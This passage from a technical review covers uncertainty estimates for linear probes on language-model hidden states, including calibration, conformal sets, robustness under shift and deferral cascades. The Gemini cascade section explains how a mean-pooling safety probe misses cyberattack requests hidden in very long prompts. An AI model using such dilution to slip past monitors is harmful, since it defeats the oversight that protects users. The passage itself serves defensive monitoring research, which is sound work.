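Wang and colleagues report two measures of uncertainty. "Alea" is the average entropy of the label, the same as the aleatoric part of the earlier split, but in nats rather than bits, so its maximum is 0.69. "Episteme" is the negative entropy of the distribution over probabilities. It is zero when all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally plausible and rises as the distribution concentrates. For the olive, alea was 0.63 for "fruit" and 0.22 for "blicket". Given the judged probabilities of 57% and 91%, the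 earlier split would give epistemic parts of about 0.08 and 0.12 bits, which barely separate the familiar category from the new one. Episteme separates them clearly, at 2.3 for "fruit" and 0.49 for "blicket".

Wang and colleagues call it irrational for a probe to return a probability near 0 or 1 when episteme is low, yet the 91% for "blicket" in this example is fairly close to that. This may be because, with these settings, one example is enough to push even a moderately similar input to 0.81, as the table shows. Oddly, episteme also counts a belief split between almost 0 and almost 1 as concentrated. They used the variance of the logit instead to detect unfamiliar images, partly because it depends less on the prior.

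### Few examples and noise images

All of the paper's experiments use image models. Wang and colleagues trained three small networks on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes and probed them for colour, size and shape. They compared their Gaussian process probe with an ordinary linear probe, a support vector machine (SVM, a linear classifier that seeks the widest gap between the classes) and a bootstrap ensemble of 100 linear probes. The Gaussian process probe had about the same AUROC as the ordinary linear probe, so the Bayesian calculation did not help to rank the images. Both probes could pick up colour from as few as ten examples.

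The Gaussian process probe did help with fuzzy labels. Some positive examples were randomly relabelled as negative, so that the correct probability for a positive image was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The Gaussian process probe's probabilities were closer to these values than the ensemble's at every sample size. When the correct value was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more examples. A linear probe with more coordinates than examples can fit random labels perfectly, so each member of the ensemble probably learned the random labels as if they were correct. A stronger penalty on the weights would have made the ensemble less extreme, so the prior's advantage may come partly from regularisation.

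They also tested whether the variance could be used to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on the shapes and ten tasks with real photographs, such as dogs versus snakes. It performed about as well as the best specialised method on each task. But the unfamiliar images were all random noise, which is probably much easier to detect than a statement on a new topic.

### What the Bayesian step adds when data are plentiful

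Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, applied Bayesian regression to frozen language models with three to eight billion parameters. Their method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, predicts whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct:

1. Sort the training questions by whether the model answered them correctly.
2. For each group, fit Bayesian regressions that predict how every coordinate changes from one layer to the next, given the 16 main components of the earlier layer.
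3. For a new question, compute how much better one group's regression explains each observed change than the other's.
4. Feed the 100 most informative of these ratios into a sparse logistic regression, and combine its score with the model's own probability for the answer it chose (the softmax confidence).

They fitted the regressions on 99,842 questions and evaluated the method on about 14,000 from the MMLU test of general knowledge. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Every column after the first also includes the softmax confidence.

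| Model | Softmax confidence | Raw hidden states | Bayesian regression | Ordinary regression | Simple Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.773 |

On Qwen3-8B, the method scores 0.8291, much higher than softmax confidence, but a sparse logistic regression on the raw hidden states scores 0.8289 and ordinary regression scores 0.8297. On each of the four models, at least one non-Bayesian variant did slightly better than the Bayesian one, though the differences are well within the variation between repetitions. The "simple Gaussian" records only the mean and variance of each coordinate's change in the two groups and does not use the previous layer.

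The Bayesian step made so little difference because the dataset was large. Averaged over the training inputs, hᵀVh is at most σ² times the number of fitted weights divided by the number of examples. Each regression had 17 weights, counting the constant. Even if a model had answered only 10,000 of the training questions wrongly, the epistemic part would add less than 0.2% to the predictive variance. The gain on Qwen3-8B came from using the hidden states, not from the Bayesian step. For open-ended trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues dropped the regressions to save computation and trained a sparse probe directly on the activations. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, against 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy.

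A Bayesian probe is more useful when it has few training examples, or when its inputs point in directions the training data didn't cover. Evaluating a probe on MMLU questions similar to those it was trained on doesn't test either case.

### Platt and isotonic scaling

If the user only needs probabilities that match observed frequencies, there are simpler methods. Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, on held-out labelled statements and replaces the probability σ(z) with

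σ(Az + B)

If a probe is overconfident, Platt scaling fits an A below 1, which pulls its probabilities towards 0.5, while B corrects a general lean towards "yes" or "no". Isotonic scaling can fit any curve that never decreases. If six held-out statements have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of rising score, the third and fourth are in the wrong order, so isotonic scaling pools them and returns 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This flexibility is risky with so few statements, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 are each based on only two statements. Platt scaling is safer for small held-out sets.

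Neither method can add information that the score lacks. On Qwen3-8B, isotonic scaling cut the ECE of the softmax confidence from 0.258 to 0.013, lower than the ECE of any of Dakhmouche and colleagues' other scores after the same scaling (0.022 to 0.031). Yet the softmax confidence was by far the worst of these scores at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Both methods give a single probability that combines every source of uncertainty, with no separate epistemic part. In the two-coordinate example, inputs A and B have the same logit, so any curve fitted to logits gives them the same probability, even though only one of them is familiar. A user can combine the two approaches by computing the averaged probability and then rescaling it.

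### Training for calibration

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, built calibration into the probe's training. They studied language models that act as judges, reasoning about two responses to a question and picking the better one. They trained a linear regression on 4,000 examples to predict, from a middle-layer hidden state at the last token, whether the judge's pick was right. They minimised the Brier score and clipped the output to between 0 and 1. They compared the probe with the confidence that the judge stated in words and with the winner's share of the votes among ten sampled judgments. The table gives the ECE for two of their eight judges.

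| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Vote of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The training examples came from the same collection as PPE Correctness, while the other two sets were new to the probe. The probe did best on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, with one judgment instead of ten, and worst on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues call it conservative and consider this an advantage where false confidence is harmful. But its estimates may simply have stayed close to the success rate it learned in training. Llama 70B was right on roughly 60 to 75% of the training questions, depending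 on the type, but on 89% of RewardBench.

The probe was well calibrated but not good at finding mistakes. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.58 for Llama 70B and ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the seven judges tested. It was still the best of the methods compared for five of the seven. For the weaker judges, the probe's output mostly reflected the judge's overall accuracy.

The choice of loss seemed to affect calibration a lot. In a separate comparison on PPE Correctness with Llama 70B, the ECE was 0.037 with the Brier score and 0.150 with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a logistic probe. With unlimited data, correct probabilities minimise both losses, so the gap probably reflects overfitting. When a weight vector can separate the training data, training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the magnitude of the logits, whereas moving the regression's outputs beyond 0 and 1 doesn't reduce its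 loss. On RewardBench the order reversed, with an ECE of 0.120 for the Brier score and 0.065 for cross-entropy. The comparison doesn't show whether Platt scaling or a stronger penalty would have fixed the cross-entropy probe's calibration just as well.

A probe trained with Brier loss gives the same kind of uncertainty as a rescaled one, a single probability that the judge is right. No loss function makes up for having too few wrong answers in the training data. Hager and colleagues tried to solve that problem with dropout in the language model.

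### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a probability. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled statements that the probe did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the probe gave the correct label.
3. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as the threshold.
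4. For a new statement, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A statement with probabilities of 0.55 for "true", 0.35 for "false" and 0.10 for "neither" gets the set {true, false}, and one with 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets {true}. If new statements come from the same source as those set aside, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This holds however poor the probe is, but a poor probe returns larger sets.

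The 90% coverage is an average over all statements. If five out of six statements are about cities and have 98% coverage, coverage of the remaining sixth can be as low as 50%. The size of a set also doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, since a fuzzy label and a badly trained probe can both produce a set with two labels.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* combines conformal prediction with sAwMIL, a probe that classifies statements as "true", "false" or "neither". It has one linear classifier for each answer, and these use the most informative tokens in a statement instead of only the last one. A further regression scales and shifts their scores to produce three probabilities. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the language model cannot have learned whether they are true. The paper uses about 55% of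 the statements for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing, on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The comparison included ordinary true/false probes with conformal prediction added, which returned "neither" whenever the prediction set did not contain exactly one label. They still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. A probe trained only to separate true from false may give an invented statement an extreme score, and conformal prediction relies on that score. A three-way SVM without conformal prediction did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token, though it transferred less well to other topics. Probes therefore seem to recognise invented statements because such statements were included in their training data.

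The third label lets the probe predict when the language model doesn't know something, which is not possible with just a Bayesian posterior over the probe's weights or a calibration curve. But the probe may have learned to recognise odd-looking names. The paper recommends checking the approach on more natural examples, and real but obscure towns would be a harder test than Staakess.

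## Do the estimates hold on new kinds of input, and are they good enough to defer on?

A calibration curve or a conformal threshold works only if new inputs resemble the held-out ones used to set it. In use, a probe is run on topics, writing styles and text lengths that its training data lacked, and this is when a user most needs to know which verdicts to pass on to a slower judge.

### Whole networks under growing shift

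Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of estimating a whole network's uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. For two sets of photographs, they trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

Under mild distortion, the methods had similarly low ECEs. As the distortion grew, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method, but ensembles of ten networks worsened least. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number fitted on held-out data, gave a low ECE on clean images but a much higher one under strong distortion.

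One of the seven methods applies dropout only before the network's last layer, which makes it fairly close to dropout on a probe. Ovadia and colleagues found that this method gave lower uncertainty on shifted data than dropout applied throughout the network. Most methods were also highly confident when a network trained on handwritten digits received images that were not digits.

Researchers have not settled which method works best on shifted inputs. A variational method did better than ensembles on shifted digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), a study of networks for self-driving cars, cites a later comparison of ensembles, MC dropout and Bayesian models that found no conclusive ranking, though ensembles and MC dropout both gave cautious estimates under shift.

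### Probes trained on other questions

The broadest evidence on probes comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, usually on 1,800 examples, to predict how good a language model's answers were. Their test framework, ProbeDrift, makes the training data increasingly different from the test questions.

They measured success with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discarded answers from most to least uncertain and tracked the average quality of the rest. A PRR of 1 means the order was perfect, 0 means it was no better than random, and a negative value means it was worse than random. The table gives the PRR for short answers, averaged over three question sets, for probes with Azaria and Mitchell's MLP design.

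| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | Gemma-2-9B, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One other question set | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

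The probability that the language model assigned to its own answer did better on the shifted data, with a PRR of 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. This signal is much simpler and needs no training. Only one of the 11 probe-based methods tested ever beat it on short answers under shift, and only by 0.02. On long answers, it was no better than random, but the probes were not much better. The middle-layer probe for Llama fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on the rest.

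Several design choices had little effect on familiar data but a large effect under shift. On familiar data, averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens gave a PRR of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for using only the last token. With probes trained on a different task, the PRRs were 0.25 and 0.09. The choice of layer had a similar effect, as the table shows.

The probe's own design mattered less, except for how a linear probe was fitted. On a different task, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent had a PRR of 0.26, about the same as the MLP, but one fitted by an exact formula had only 0.05. With 1,800 examples and about 4,000 coordinates, the exact solution can fit the noise in the training labels perfectly, while gradient descent probably stops short of that. A ridge penalty raised the exact solution's PRR only to 0.11, though a stronger penalty might have raised it further.

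For long answers, the result also depended on the measure of answer quality. On medical research questions, a probe trained and tested on an automatic score of factual consistency had a PRR of 0.39 on familiar data and 0.04 when trained on the nine other datasets instead. With GPT-5's judgments used for both training and testing, the figures were 0.69 and 0.31. But a probe trained on GPT-5's judgments and tested against the consistency score had a PRR of −0.08 on familiar data. Some apparent failures of robustness may therefore be due to disagreement between measures of answer quality.

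Stacey and colleagues did not test MC dropout or deep ensembles, but two of their findings are relevant to both. A probe trained directly on each dataset still did well, so the hidden states still contained the relevant information. However, the relation between that information and correctness had changed. Dropout runs and ensemble members all learn the relation in their training data, so on new kinds of input they can agree with each other and be wrong.

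The other finding is more encouraging for ensembles. Across five random seeds, the PRR of the last-layer probe on science questions had a standard deviation of 0.03 on familiar data and 0.18 on a different task. Probes with such different PRRs must rank the answers differently, so they disagree more on unfamiliar data. Nobody has yet shown that they disagree most about the wrong answers.

Stacey and colleagues also tried using distance from the training data to decide how much to rely on the probe. Their Hybrid Back-Off method uses Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which the training states vary little. The further a hidden state lies from the training states, the more weight the method gives to the language model's answer probability. Beyond the median training distance, it uses only the answer probability. For Llama's short answers, the method's PRR was 0.66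 on familiar data, 0.61 after training on the nine other datasets, and 0.57 under the larger shifts, where it matched the PRR of the answer probability alone.

This distance is closely related to hᵀVh, the epistemic variance of a Bayesian linear probe, so such a probe could give a similar warning. The warning is only useful if there is a better estimate to fall back on. On long answers, where the answer probability is uninformative, backing off lowered Llama's PRR on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20.

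### Medical questions in four styles

Changing the task changes many things at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) studied some of these changes separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four styles. For each of four language models with two to eight billion parameters, they trained linear probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in every style.

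The AUROC and ECE columns below are averages over the four models. The last two columns are for Llama-3-8B. The best threshold is the one that would have given the best balance of errors on the test statements themselves.

| Style | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt scaling | Best threshold | Accuracy at 0.5 and at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.64 | 74.0%, 76.5% |
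| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.97 | 64.5%, 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 1.00 | 59.5%, 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.04 | 63.0%, 68.0% |

Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic scaling reduced it only to 0.234. Isotonic scaling did well on the textbook style (0.094) but badly on the patient style (0.318). Mishra and colleagues appear to have fitted the curves on about 100 textbook statements and applied them to every style, which would explain the difference.

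Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style reached an ECE of 0.05, the usual mark of good calibration. But each test used only about 100 statements, so few that the share of correct statements in each bin fluctuates by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated probe would typically have an ECE of about 0.07 to 0.10. The result for the textbook style may therefore be about as good as the test could show.

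The best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, but even choosing it on the test data raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points, because moving the threshold corrected some verdicts and made others wrong. In the clinical-note style, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that it changed about 73 of 200 verdicts, 42 for the better and 31 for the worse. This variation in the best threshold matters more for deferral, where a user needs the doubtful cases to fall in a predictable range of scores.

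Changing the medical specialty lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, but changing the exam lowered it by 0.12 on MMLU questions and by 0.21 on MedMCQA questions. The AUROC on MedMCQA was 0.56, not much better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of the training exam, with the answers unchanged, made no difference. When the language model rewrote the answers too, the AUROC was 0.73. One possible reason is that the rewriting model tended to make correct answers longer. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten exam questions and 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. The probe may therefore have done worse on MedMCQA because it could no longer use answer length, which has little to do with medicine.

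Here too, a signal from the language model's own output held up well. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "yes". The AUROC of this signal matched the probe's on the two larger models, and it fell by 0.063 on average when the style changed, compared with 0.095 for the probe.

### Two thresholds and a risk-coverage curve

To defer, a user sets two thresholds on the probe's probability. A probability below the lower threshold counts as "no", and one above the upper threshold counts as "yes". Cases in between go to a slower judge, such as a person or a large language model. Coverage is the share of cases the probe decides, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Plotting risk against coverage as the thresholds vary gives a risk-coverage curve.

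Suppose a probe classifies 100 statements and gets 20 wrong. We sort the statements into five groups of 20 by how far the probe's probability is from 0.5. The probe makes 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 errors in these groups, going from most certain to least certain. The judge gets 10% of every group wrong, which is 2 errors per group.

| Deferred | Coverage | Risk | Total errors, probe and judge | Total if uncertainty were unrelated to errors |
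|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 80% | 12.5% | 12 | 18 |
| 40 | 60% | 6.7% | 8 | 16 |
| 60 | 40% | 2.5% | 7 | 14 |
| 80 | 20% | 0% | 8 | 12 |
| 100 | 0% | – | 10 | 10 |

With 60 statements deferred, the probe and judge together make seven errors, while the judge alone would make ten. The probe makes one error on the 40 statements it is most certain about, where the judge would make four, so deferring more than 60 adds errors. In the last column, where the probe's uncertainty is useless, the pair never beats the judge. The PRR of this imaginary probe is about 0.7, a little higher than the best result in the ProbeDrift table.

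The thresholds need not be symmetrical around 0.5. Let p be the probability of "yes", and suppose a false alarm costs a, a miss costs m and a deferral costs d, including the judge's own mistakes. Answering "yes" costs (1 − p)a on average, and answering "no" costs pm. Deferral is the cheapest option when

d/m < p < 1 − d/a

If a miss has a loss of 1, a false alarm 10 and a deferral 0.2, deferring gives the lowest expected loss when the probe's probability p is between 0.2 and 0.98. These thresholds assume that p is calibrated. If an overconfident probe returns 0.993 when the calibrated value is 0.88, it raises an alarm in a case that should have gone to the judge.

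### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested this arrangement, known as a cascade, on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe uses hidden states that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes. It classifies the prompts with extreme scores and sends the rest to a language model instructed to classify them.

On test data, their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifying every prompt, had 2.04%. When the probe deferred 8% of prompts to Flash, the combined error was lower than that of either alone. A cascade of the two could also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from deferred prompts. If those are of average length, a cascade at one fiftieth of the cost defers about 2% of prompts, and deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much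 as using Flash for everything.

The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings of the cascade. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best settings by comparing thresholds on test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The evidence that the cascade reduces cost is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces error.

All their test sets differed from the training data in some way, and the difference in prompt length shows a limit of deferral. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens with a logit of 6 each, in a prompt of 500,000 tokens where the rest have a logit of −4. The average is −3.99, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless with high confidence and the cascade never passes it on. Dropout runs or a bootstrap ensemble would hardly help, because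 they start from an average hidden state that is almost the same with or without the attack. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of text missed only 3% of the attacks in very long prompts.

The cascade used the probe's plain score to decide when to defer. Dropout or an ensemble would improve the cascade only if, among prompts with similar scores, the probe more often misclassified those whose predictions had a larger spread.

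### A fair test of spread

A user could test a spread measure as follows:

1. Train the probe, and choose the dropout rate or the number of ensemble members on held-out data of the familiar kind.
2. Take the verdicts from the deterministic pass and calibrate its probabilities on the same held-out data.
3. Rank the test cases by how close the calibrated probability is to 0.5, and rank them again by spread.
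4. Defer the same number of cases under each ranking, for example 5%, 10% and 20%, and count the errors that remain.
5. Do this on familiar cases, on a nearby shift such as a new topic, and on a larger one such as a new task.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new training samples and random seeds.

Calibrating the baseline matters because it can change which cases look doubtful. If Platt scaling subtracts 2 from every logit, a case with a raw logit of 2 moves to a probability of 0.5 and becomes the first to defer. If spread is compared with an uncalibrated score, it could appear to give an improvement that Platt scaling would have given by fitting two parameters.

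Applying both rankings to the same verdicts separates better warnings from better accuracy. Deferring the same number of cases under each ranking is just as important, because a method can always leave fewer errors by deferring more.

In live use, nobody can rank future cases in advance, so the test should also report what share of cases a threshold fixed on familiar data would defer after a shift. A cascade designed to defer 8% of cases could cost far more to run if it started deferring 60%.

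Training a probe several times guards against judging it by an unrepresentative run. In the ProbeDrift study, a last-layer probe trained on a different task had a PRR of −0.33 on science questions with one seed, but the average over five seeds was −0.02. Changing the seed has no effect on a regularised linear probe, so the user has to resample the training data instead.

The comparison also needs a paired interval, computed from the difference between the two methods on the same cases. Suppose a probe makes 250 errors on 1,000 statements, and each method defers 200 statements. Deferring by the calibrated score catches 110 errors, and deferring by the spread catches 125. If the two counts were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 14, so a gain of 15 could easily be luck. But if both methods catch the same 90 errors, the difference depends only on the 20 caught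 by the score alone and the 35 caught by the spread alone. The standard error is then about √55 ≈ 7.4, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 30. When several statements come from the same fact, the user should resample them together, as Mishra and colleagues did with their correct and incorrect answers.

### How failures show

Each kind of failure leaves a different trace in labelled data from the new setting.

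| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The scores move up or down but keep roughly the same order | AUROC changes little, ECE rises, and the share of deferred cases jumps or collapses |
| The scores no longer follow correctness | AUROC is near 0.5 and the risk-coverage curve is flat |
| The probe is certain and wrong | Risk stays well above zero even at low coverage |
| All runs or members make the same mistake | Unanimous verdicts contain many errors |
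| The judge makes the same mistakes as the probe | Risk falls with deferral, but total errors hardly change |

A small amount of labelled data from the new setting can correct a change in the scale of the scores. But if the scores no longer rank inputs correctly, no threshold can fix that, so the user has to retrain the probe or rely on another signal.

Confident errors are the hardest to notice in use because they never reach the judge. Mishra and colleagues sorted 32 of the most confident errors on Llama-3-8B by type. In 14, the probe accepted a wrong answer that sounded medically plausible. In 11, it accepted a wrong answer and rejected the correct answer to the same question. For example, on a question about p-values, it gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. In the other seven, it rejected a correct answer that contained a negation, such as a statement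 that a drug was not the likely cause of a symptom.

A user can look for such errors by sending the judge a random sample of the confident verdicts along with the doubtful ones. If a reliable judge finds no errors in 300 sampled confident verdicts, the error rate among confident verdicts is probably below 1%, at least for the kinds of input in that sample.
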